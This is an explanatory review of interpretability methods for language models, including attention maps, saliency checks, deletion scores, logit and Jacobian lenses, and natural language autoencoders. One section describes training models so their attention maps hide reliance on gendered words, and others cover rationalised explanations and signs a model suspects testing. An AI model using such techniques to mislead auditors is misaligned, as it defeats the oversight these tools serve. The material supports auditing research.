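They first checked whether each task needed attention by forcing the weights to be equal and comparing F1 scores. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds. The score went from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news-sorting task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The swapped weights prove little on these tasks, because any weights would do. On diabetes the score dropped from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention helped the model somewhat there.

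Next they retrained the network eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied a great deal between runs, so the differences Jain and Wallace had found were less remarkable than they looked. The variation can also count against attention maps. If two equally good copies of a model give different maps of the same text, a reader can't tell which one to believe, unless the copies really do reason differently.

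Their third test handed the attention weights to a much simpler network that looks at each word without its neighbours. If the weights are arbitrary, they should not help it. They also trained a complete adversary, a network that copies the original's outputs while keeping its attention far from the original's, by minimising

difference in outputs − λ × difference in attention

where λ sets how much the second part counts. They then gave the adversary's weights to the simple network too.

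| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself. It did badly with the adversary's weights on three of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something real about which words matter.

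The simple network shows that the attention weights pick out words that matter for the task, since another model can predict the label from them. It cannot show that the LSTM relied on those words. Someone trying to explain a failure needs to know what the LSTM relied on, which may be something that does not help with the task.

The adversarial training also worked better than the paper's title suggests. On IMDb, one adversarial model had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, while its attention differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69. This single trained model, with its own consistent attention, makes almost the same predictions as the original but produces very different attention maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that such models exist for some classification tasks and should give pause to anyone who wants one true explanation from attention.

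Tutek and Šnajder doubt that this test shows much in either direction. An adversary that has to copy the original model's outputs also copies its mistakes, which may push it towards the same patterns. Without knowing which explanations are reasonable, nobody can tell a misleading map from a second good one. The method may also not extend far beyond classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce attention different from the original model's in two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

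### Training a model to hide what it relies on

An auditor has a more practical worry than whether alternative maps exist: could a developer arrange for a model to show a misleading one? Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set of forbidden words, such as "he" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to training:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words)

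When λ is 1, the penalty is 4.6 if the forbidden words receive 99% of the attention and 0.01 if they receive 1%. The penalty does not prevent the model from using those words.

Pruthi and colleagues trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They had removed some of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that gender would be a useful clue. An LSTM with attention was 96.4% accurate and put 50.3% of its attention on gendered words. When training penalised attention to those words, the share fell to 0.08% and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The same kind of model reached only 93.3% without access to the gendered words.

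The reliance is harder to dispute in a second task, where the researchers labelled biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns. A simple model with attention directly over the word vectors scored 100% with the pronouns and 66.8% without them. With the penalty, attention on the pronouns fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, but accuracy was still 99.2%. The model must have been using the pronouns even though its attention map gave them almost no weight.

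A word with almost no attention can still decide the output if the model makes the word's vector longer. If the weight on the exclamation mark in the boiler message falls from 0.10 to 0.001, raising v from 6 to 600 keeps its contribution at 0.60. In an LSTM, recurrent connections also carry information from a forbidden word into the hidden states of its neighbours, which the penalty does not apply to.

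The trick reduced accuracy on one task, which mixed film reviews with irrelevant sentences from Wikipedia. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6% when attention on the review nearly vanished, apparently because hiding half the text is harder than hiding a few words.

Pruthi and colleagues show that a clean map proves nothing about whether the model uses the forbidden words if the person presenting it also controlled the training. They do not claim that ordinary models hide anything. Many people who saw the altered maps believed them. An auditor would do better to remove the gendered words and see whether the predictions change.

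### Randomising the weights behind a saliency map

Gradients did well in these experiments, but mostly as the standard of comparison. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency methods directly, using networks that classify images. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the map after each step. A network with random weights has lost what it learned, so a map that explains its learned behaviour should change.

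Randomising the network's upper layers changed plain gradient maps but hardly changed maps from two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The Guided maps still outlined the object in the photograph, much as an edge detector would without using the network. People had found these maps convincing because they were sharp and traced the right shape.

The check was done on images, but gradient-times-input could have a related weakness with text, even though a sentence has no edges to trace. The score multiplies the gradient by the token's vector, so if the token vectors stay the same while the later layers are randomised, a token with an unusually long vector will tend to keep a high score. Passing the check also proves little by itself, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong token.

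### Deleting and keeping the top tokens

Researchers who want a score for a particular map mostly use two measures that DeYoung and colleagues standardised in 2020 in a benchmark called ERASER. Let p be the probability the model gives to its original answer:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top tokens)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top tokens alone)

If the map has found what the model used, deleting the top tokens should weaken the prediction a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those tokens should weaken it very little (low sufficiency). Some papers reverse the sufficiency score so that higher is better, so its direction is worth checking before comparing results.

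To get probabilities from the small message sorter, apply the standard logistic function to 4y − 2, which gives 0.74 for the full message. Take one top token from each map:

| Map | Top token | p without it | Comprehensiveness | p with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | leaking | 0.99 | −0.25 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Gradient times input | ! | 0.22 | 0.52 | 1.00 | −0.26 |

Gradient-times-input wins on both scores. Deleting the word that attention prefers even makes the model more confident.

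No tenant would send a message consisting of one exclamation mark, and the sorter may never have seen anything like it in training. When deletion changes a model's confidence, the cause may be the missing token or the unfamiliar input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists this among the limits of such tests, and adds that deleting a token can also remove useful context. Repetition causes a different error. If a message ends in two exclamation marks and either would be enough, deleting one changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is near zero for a token that the model does use.

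Later researchers have tried to reduce the problem. Some weaken a token's vector instead of deleting the token, which keeps the input closer to normal. Others average the effect of deleting different numbers of tokens, or rescale the scores to compare models. Researchers can also avoid the problem by planting a shortcut in the training data, so that they know which token a map should mark.

### The language models of 2025 and 2026

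The attention experiments of 2019 mostly used small classifiers with attention just before the output, so their results provide little evidence about today's language models. Serrano and Smith warned that counting changed decisions would be too coarse a measure for a model that chooses among thousands of next words, because almost any disturbance might change the choice.

The reason for the trouble does carry over to newer models, and it has become worse. After the first few layers, the running vector at each token already holds information from earlier tokens, as an LSTM's hidden state did. Muse Glimmer's attention heads also produce 1,664 maps for one text, so a designer has to select or average them. Most of Kimi K3's layers have no ordinary attention weights to draw.

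In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort explanation methods by the type of transformer they apply to. Their summary table lists attention-based methods for models such as BERT, which read a whole text at once, and for encoder-decoder models, such as translation systems, which process one text and generate another. For GPT-type models, which generate one token after another and include most current chatbots, it lists saliency methods, written reasoning and work on internal mechanisms, but no attention-based method. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues consider the gap between plausible and faithful explanations an older problem that the size and design of language models have made worse.

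Saliency methods have been easier to extend, and researchers now apply them to answers many tokens long. "Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations" tests whether highlighted tokens reveal if a language model given a document and a question answers from the document or from what it learned in training. The highlights scored well on faithfulness but were not necessarily a good guide to whether the model had used the document. This is probably the most useful recent result for someone who investigates failures, because it means a map can pick out tokens whose deletion lowers the model's confidence and still leave the investigator unsure where the answer came from.

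The same thesis compares highlights of single tokens with highlights that link pairs of tokens or phrases. Linked phrases did best on most measures, but there was a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotators. The thesis also examines faithfulness tests for written reasoning, a different kind of explanation. Training a model to do better on one test did not reliably improve its results on the others, so a single "faithfulness" score may apply only to the test that produced it.

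### When the two deletion scores disagree

In *Lost in Interpretation* (May 2026), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues measured both plausibility and faithfulness. They asked two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, to classify a text, quote the words that served as evidence, and write a short explanation. These highlights come from the model's own report rather than from its attention or gradients, but readers still see a text with a few marked words, and researchers can still test the highlights by deleting those words.

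The texts were in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali. The model wrote its explanation in the language of the text in one condition and in English in the other, as a company with English-speaking auditors might require. In both, it quoted evidence in the original language. Banerjee and colleagues compared these quotations with evidence that human annotators had marked. In a separate check, they found that this agreement correlated with people's ratings of how convincing the explanations were (0.67).

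They also used simpler versions of the two deletion scores. Comprehensiveness is the share of texts whose label changes when the quoted words are removed, and sufficiency is the share whose label stays the same when only the quoted words are kept. Higher scores are better for both.

Three tasks, four languages and two models gave 24 comparisons. Switching to English explanations lowered comprehensiveness in all 24, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. Agreement with human annotators rose in 16. For Qwen on Hindi fact-checking, comprehensiveness fell from 0.579 to 0.101 while agreement rose from 0.197 to 0.243. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.01, so a general decline in task performance does not explain the drop in comprehensiveness. In hate-speech detection, however, agreement fell about as often as it rose. The researchers suspect that slang and cultural cues are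 lost in the switch to English.

One example is a Hindi text about a woman who took an umbrella because it was raining. When Qwen explained its answer in Hindi, it quoted both the rain and the umbrella, and masking those two phrases changed the answer. When it explained its answer in English, it quoted only the rain. That explanation reads well, but masking the phrase it quoted did not change the answer. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because masking two phrases removes more of the text than masking one.

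Sufficiency rose in all 24 comparisons, so by the usual reading the English condition made the evidence less faithful on one score and more faithful on the other. Banerjee and colleagues interpret this combination as a sign of rationalisation, in which the model quotes words that would justify the answer by themselves but that it did not need. They recommend checking explanations in the language of the input and treating English ones as summaries for communication.

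The study's interpretation may be right, but the scores could also have changed because the instruction to write in English made the label less sensitive to missing text. A model that gives the same label whatever it reads would score 0 on comprehensiveness and 1 on sufficiency, regardless of which words it quoted, so lower sensitivity would move both scores in the directions the study found. Masking random phrases of the same length in both conditions would help to tell the two explanations apart.

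## Whether a simplified stand-in keeps matching the model

A stand-in replaces the model, unlike a deletion test, which runs on the model itself. It is therefore useful only while it matches the model. Designers usually fit stand-ins to ordinary inputs, but the inputs that make a model fail are often unusual, so the stand-in may not match the model on them.

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and S(x) the output that the stand-in implies. For a collection of inputs D,

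agreement(D) = share of the inputs x in D for which S(x) = M(x)

A designer can measure agreement on ordinary inputs, but an investigator needs to know it for the inputs on which the model fails. If the stand-in differs from the model on a share d of all inputs, and the model fails on a share f, then the designer's figure guarantees only that

agreement on failures ≥ 1 − d/f

If the landlord's message sorter mislabels 200 of 10,000 messages and a stand-in disagrees with it on 100, overall agreement is 99%. But all 100 disagreements could fall among the mislabelled messages, where agreement would be only 50%. The replacement models used to build attribution graphs carry the same risk, because they are also trained on ordinary text.

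### Balanced brackets and computer code

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, simplified one part at a time, and measured how closely the simplified networks matched the originals on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their first task was an artificial language of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a network must find the most recent opening bracket that is still open. In "( [ ] { }", that is the round one.

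The network had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer appeared to work out how deeply nested each position was, and the second used the depth to find the matching bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- Dimensionality reduction: they took the queries and keys from 1,000 training sentences, found the directions along which these vectors varied most, and kept only the first few of 32.
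- Clustering: they sorted the queries and keys into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of its nearest group.
- One-hot attention: they gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, which requires no data.

Researchers routinely use the first two to draw pictures. In a plot of the main directions, queries and keys from the same depth pointed the same way, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that the network matches brackets by depth. The experiment tests whether the few directions shown in such a plot are enough to predict what the network does.

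| Simplification | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | How the network looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 32 dimensions, brackets | Nearly 100% the same predictions | Considerably fewer on new arrangements | Worse than it is |
| 8 of 32 dimensions, brackets | Similar errors at depths up to 10 | Poor at depths 11 and 12, where the network often succeeds | Worse than it is |
| One-hot attention, brackets | Close match | Slightly more accurate than the network on deeper nesting | Better than it is |
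| 16 of 64 dimensions in one head, repeated words in code | 75% the same predictions | As low as 61% | Worse than it is |

A bracket sentence counted as familiar if its arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, even if the types of bracket were different. The original network was also almost perfect on new arrangements, so anyone who studied the four-dimensional version would have predicted failures that did not happen.

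One-hot attention misleads in the opposite direction by hiding the network's mistakes, which is worse for someone looking for faults. On sentences nested more deeply than any in training, the original network was right only about 75% of the time. In some of its errors, it gave the right bracket the most attention but also gave too much to other positions. One-hot attention removes this excess and so corrects the mistake. An attention map that marked only the top position would show the right bracket but not the excess attention that caused the error.

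The simplified networks worked very well on familiar sentences but broke down on new arrangements, where they usually attended to a position an even number of places away from the right one. They did this because they had kept whether a depth was odd or even but lost some of the finer detail. In the following invented example, each key has a large number for odd or even and a small one for the exact depth, and the query is (3, 1).

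| Candidate | Key | Full score | Score from the first number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right bracket, depth 3 | (3, 1) | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong bracket, depth 5 | (3, −1) | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong bracket, depth 2 | (−3, 0) | −9 | −9 |

With the full scores, the right bracket gets 88% of the attention. With only the first number, it ties with the bracket at depth 5. The first number accounts for 27 of the 29 units of squared length in the keys (93%), so a method that keeps the largest variation will drop the second number. The loss would go unnoticed on a sentence with no bracket at depth 5.

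Length complicates the split between familiar and unfamiliar sentences, because the familiar ones were short, with at most 30 tokens. When Friedman and colleagues tried new sentences from the same source as the training data, the results were nearly identical to those for long sentences with new arrangements. The warning is therefore broader, since the simplified network could fail even on ordinary sentences if they are long.

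The researchers then trained four-layer networks to predict the next character in Java functions and tested them on code in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They counted only characters that the original network predicted correctly. The simplified networks agreed with the originals more often on Java than on the other languages, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference was larger for closing brackets and repeated names, which depend on one precise detail earlier in the code, than for spaces and keywords. The figures of 75% and 61% come from a head that appeared to copy repeated words.

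But agreement between the stand-in and the model did not clearly fall on Java functions with deeper nesting. In two further tests on a language of simple commands, it stayed high in one and fell only slightly in the other. A stand-in can therefore keep matching the model on some unfamiliar inputs. All these networks were tiny by current standards, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time, whereas explaining a real failure would usually require simplifying several.

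They suggest that fitting the simplification to unusual inputs as well might narrow the gap. But someone would have to know which unusual inputs to include, and a method that keeps only the largest variation could still discard a small detail that matters.

### A unit that changes meaning with the dataset

Labels for a model's units have a similar weakness. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a unit's apparent meaning changed with the dataset used to interpret it. Friedman and colleagues cite the study as a warning about methods that label a unit from the examples that activate it most.

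Suppose a unit's value is 3 if a sentence contains a date, 3 if it is a question, and 6 if it is both. An analyst searches an encyclopedia, which contains few questions, finds that the top sentences all contain dates, and labels the unit "dates". Another analyst searches a set of customer enquiries that contain no dates and labels it "questions". Each label fits every example its analyst saw, but someone relying on either label would not expect a question containing a date to activate the unit twice as strongly as anything in either set of examples.

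### The logit lens

Other stand-ins turn a hidden state directly into words, so the reader does not have to interpret a plot. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, adds the least to the model. It applies the model's final output step early, to the hidden state h_ℓ after layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, W_U is the model's own table of output weights, and softmax is the rule that also turns attention scores into shares. Because each layer of a standard transformer adds to the running vector, the final vector is

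h_L = h_ℓ + everything the later layers add

The logit lens gives the output the model would produce if the layers after the one being read did nothing. *U-Space* (2026) describes this as treating those layers as the identity function. A display can apply the lens at every layer and token to fill a grid with words.

The logit lens needs no training of its own, so it cannot pick up the biases of a particular dataset. But it skips the later layers, and a concept may be stored in a form that only those layers can convert into a word. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the logit lens favours some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. A reader who sees nonsense at layer 10 can't tell whether the state contains nothing relevant or the lens is unsuitable for that layer.

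### Lenses fitted to a model

The tuned lens tries to correct for the missing layers. It gives each layer its own table of weights A_ℓ and list of constants b_ℓ:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the tuned lens's output as close as possible to the model's final output, so the lens can hide the steps in between. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model might still be working with "Texas" at a layer where a good tuned lens already shows "Austin", because the hidden state contains enough information to guess the answer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports that Gurnee and colleagues observed this tendency to "skip ahead".

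In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, which measures how a hidden state affects the final one instead of learning to predict the output. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, with one for each pairing of a number in the current state with a number in the final one. The lens uses an average over many prompts and over the current and later positions t′:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)

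Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Otherwise, the two can favour different words. For example, a model without the rescaling might have two words, "the" and "Texas", with output weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the hidden state h_ℓ = (2, 0), the logit lens gives "the" a probability of 88%. If the later layers tend to turn the first number into evidence for "Texas", the rows of J_ℓ might be (0.2, 0) and (1, 0.5). Then J_ℓ h_ℓ is (0.4, 2), and the Jacobian lens gives "Texas" a probability of 83%.

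In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), researchers told models to think of a sport without naming it. One model described the thud of a boot against a sphere. At layer 42, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. The researchers chose this high-probability cell as an illustration, so it does not show how often the method succeeds. In another model, the logit lens also showed the right word, but more weakly.

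The Jacobian lens is still a stand-in fitted to ordinary text. The true Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, but the lens uses an average, which describes what a state typically leads the model to say. "U-Space" treats this as an advantage because its goal is to find the model's general disposition rather than the state's role in one prompt. Someone investigating a particular failure wants to know the state's role in that prompt. If an unusual prompt caused the failure by making the later layers treat the state differently, the average will hide the cause.

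A lens is also fitted to a particular version of a model. The available lens for Gemma had been fitted to the base model, before it was trained to follow instructions. *Silent Dissent* (2026) therefore fitted a new lens to the version it studied, using 100 passages of text, and kept the old one as a secondary check.

All three lenses produce single tokens. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a reader who sees "photo" cannot tell whether the state stands for photoperiodism, the response of living things to day length, or something else that begins the same way. A word in the grid also doesn't prove that the model used it. Researchers can test whether it did by changing the state, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the Jacobian lens as more useful for such experiments than the other two.

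### Whole sentences from a hidden state

Natural language autoencoders describe a hidden state in a few short paragraphs of English instead of single tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the hidden state in place of one token's vector. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the state, and estimates the state from the description alone.

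If h is the original state and ĥ is the rebuilt one, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. The researchers report the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average state, so a reconstructor that returned h̄ for every description would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

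This objective does not require the description to be readable, or even to be about the state. The descriptions are in English because both parts are first trained on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each state. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting from that style.

The descriptions have helped to explain at least one failure. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue in the message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples are independent evidence for the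 explanation, which makes it much stronger than one based only on a plausible description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit references in the description with mouse references. They then rebuilt the model's state from each version of the description and added the difference between the two to the model's actual state. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%, and some of the new lines made little sense.

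The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The descriptions were more reliable about the general theme than about specific details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

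### Why successful rebuilding doesn't explain a state

The most direct criticism came in October 2026 from Šekrst and Geld. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, they divide a description into a part that identifies the state and a claim about what the state does. In their example, a mention of words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" identifies the state, and the claim is about softening bad news. The mention may be all the reconstructor needs. In that case, the score would not change if the claim were removed or replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class.

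In symbols, let R(z) be the state that the reconstructor produces from text z, let i be the identifying part, and let c and c′ be a true and a false account of the state's role. If

R(i) = R(i + c) = R(i + c′)

then all three descriptions get the same score. This is an extreme case, since additional words usually shift the rebuilt state a little. But the score depends only on how close the result is to the original state. A false account whose wording moves it closer will beat a true one that moves it away.

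Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results fit this argument. They deleted single statements from descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuilding became. On average, deleting a true statement did more damage than deleting a false one, but deleting a false statement related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. A score that measured truth would not reward a false statement for being on the right subject. All the statements they tested were about the input text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

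A good objection to the critique is that editing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed what the model wrote, so the descriptive words have some connection to its behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows the word picks out a state, but that the researchers learned what the state did by changing it and watching the model, not from the rebuilding score. This seems right, and it also means the researchers had already run the kind of test their critics ask for.

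Šekrst and Geld disagree with the developers less than the title of their critique suggests. The developers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, advise readers to look for recurring themes, treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods. The critics' sharpest complaint is that those checks are missing where people most want to use the tool. For example, when descriptions suggest that a model suspects it is being tested, nobody can observe the suspicion directly. The developers showed that such descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common when they made the tests more realistic. But a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same pattern. Šekrst and Geld also object to Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), whose subtitle about turning Claude's "thoughts into text" makes a much stronger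 claim than the paper does.

They propose that a display show the identifying and explanatory parts in separate fields, and mark an explanation as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by changing the state. They would also report how often statements about the input are false, as a minimum estimate of how often the uncheckable statements are wrong.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this as evidence that the system's two parts worked together, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers extracted known information from the same states better than the system did.

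*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) used an artificial setting where the truth about every state was known. The two parts consistently developed private codes, false wording that the reconstructor relied on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes, because paraphrasing or translating a description barely affected the reconstruction. But a paraphrase of a false statement is still false, so their test could miss such a code.

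A November 2026 paper co-written by Mossing, one of the method's developers, has results that bear on the critique, though it does not mention it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for 500 rounds and tested how useful the descriptions were along the way. All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, rebuilding kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model might have solved a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace useful information with details that help more with rebuilding.

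One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests is close to what an investigator needs. They showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model chose wrongly, a judge had to decide from a description of its hidden state whether the mark had caused the error. They knew the answer because they had also run the question without the mark. Scores on this test did not improve after the first 100 rounds, and changes to the training method did not help. They suspect that a hidden state may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, no description of the state can supply that information, and the investigator will have to rerun the model with a changed input.

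They also measured how well a reconstructor does without any description. In one version, the verbaliser received the states at 12 consecutive positions and often quoted the text word for word. That version explained about 0.8 of the variance. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 0.64. Much of a high score can therefore come from repeating text that the model has just read and the investigator already has.

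Bazzani and Mossing added 50 rounds of training in which another language model, acting as a judge, rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions became considerably more accurate about the text, but when they used the same approach throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the extra training does not address the part of the description that Šekrst and Geld criticise.

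An autoencoder may also have to describe a model that has changed since the autoencoder was trained. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers can reuse an autoencoder on lightly retrained versions of its model, and that rebuilding got noticeably worse only for the largest model they tried. This is encouraging for anyone who maintains such a tool, but the result has the same limit because it measures rebuilding.

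### Finding feature labels that are wrong

The shortest stand-in is a label on a single feature. Language models often both write and grade these labels. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a display that helps analysts find out which labels are wrong and why. They tried it on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each hidden state from a small number of active features.

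For each feature, the analyst sees 20 texts that activate it, chosen from four levels of activation strength so that the strongest examples do not dominate. Three language models each write a label. Another set of scores measures whether each label helps a language model distinguish activating passages from random ones, and activating tokens from others in the same passage. A label that scores well on passages but badly on tokens probably captures the topic but misses a specific word or spelling.

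DECODE also measures how far the three labels agree. It splits them into phrases, gives each label a total weight of 1 to divide among its phrases, and groups phrases with similar meanings. A group's weight counts in full if all three labels contribute to it, by half if two do, and not at all if only one does. Suppose one label is "mathematics; Greek letters", another is "mathematics" and the third is "exam questions". The mathematics group has a weight of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is halved to 0.75 because only two labels contribute. Dividing by the number of labels gives an agreement score of 0.25. Agreement can still be misleading, because the three language models may share a mistake.

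The analyst first compares similar features in pairs. One feature responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked right by itself, and the problem appeared only when an expert compared the two. A reader who trusted the first label would have expected that feature to respond to "state".

Next, the analyst decides whether each remaining feature's label fits. If it doesn't, the analyst identifies which of three causes applies: the label missed a pattern in the spelling or form of words, it missed a pattern in the topic or tone, or the feature has no coherent pattern to describe. Better instructions to the labelling model could fix the first two problems, but not the third.

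Nobody can check 16,384 features by hand, so DECODE suggests which ones to inspect, and a classifier extends the analyst's judgements to the rest. Three experts each made between 138 and 168 judgements in about two hours. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five possible verdicts.

| Who judged the features | Macro-F1 |
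|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, extended by the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts' judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifier's extensions of them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set consists of features that an expert had judged by hand, and many are ambiguous, so the classifier may do better on ordinary features. One of the researchers produced the reference labels with help from a language model, so the scores measure agreement with a colleague's careful judgement, which is not necessarily correct.

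Even so, automatic scoring identified only 10% of the features that had no coherent pattern and rated 58% of those features as well explained. Individual experts identified between 67% and 87% of them. Across all 16,384 features, the experts and their classifiers classified about half as well explained and most of the rest as incoherent. These rough totals suggest that when a label explains a feature poorly, the cause is often the feature rather than the label's wording.

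The order in which people looked at the evidence also mattered. One expert read the phrases the labels had in common before reading the texts. For one feature the common phrase was "missing", and the expert found few matches and rejected the labels. The expert later noticed wordings such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision, and did the same for two other features. The other two experts looked at the texts first and didn't have this problem, so Kim and colleagues recommend that displays show the evidence before the labels.

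Another expert wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature responded, which DECODE does not allow. With that option, an analyst could test a label on the input that caused a failure, instead of judging the label by 20 examples from a general collection.

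## What non-experts learn from simple and from detailed displays

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) let people with no background in machine learning type their own prompts into a web page, read a large language model's hidden states as words, and move a state from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changed. They compared the page with Transformer Explainer, an interactive lesson on how a transformer works, in a study of 61 non-experts.

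### A grid of words

PatchLens arranges the hidden states in a grid, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the token that the logit lens ranks first for that state, with darker shading for a higher probability. The user can read along a row to see how one token's state changes from layer to layer. The last cell of the last row shows the model's prediction for the next token. Clicking a cell opens its ten highest-ranked tokens and highlights the cells that could have influenced it, which are those at earlier layers and at the same or earlier tokens.

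The models run on a remote research service instead of in the browser, so users can study large ones. Most of the examples use Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. The largest available model has 126 layers, but only 8 to 12 columns fit on a screen, so users can collapse layers or show every second one.

Lincroft and colleagues chose the plain logit lens over the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens for two reasons. The other two lenses need fitting to each model separately, which would limit the choice of models. The logit lens also uses the model's own output step, while a fitted lens adds a calculation that the model doesn't perform and that they would have to explain on the web page. They accept that the words the logit lens produces may reflect the model's state less accurately, and they print the lens's limits beside the results.

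The logit lens is easier to explain and stays closer to the model's own operations, so this choice is not simply one between simplicity and faithfulness. However, beginners who use the logit lens also have to deal with its unreliable results for early layers.

### Dragging a state into another prompt

To let users test whether the model used what a cell shows, PatchLens offers activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with a state from another run. The standard example takes three runs:

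1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". PatchLens keeps the hidden states.
2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
3. The user drags the layer-20 cell for "Tower" onto the layer-20 cell for "um", the last piece of "Colosseum". The model reads the second prompt again with that one state replaced, and the later layers carry on from there.

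If h is the hidden state at a given layer and token, the drag performs

h(second prompt, layer 20, "um") ← h(first prompt, layer 20, "Tower")

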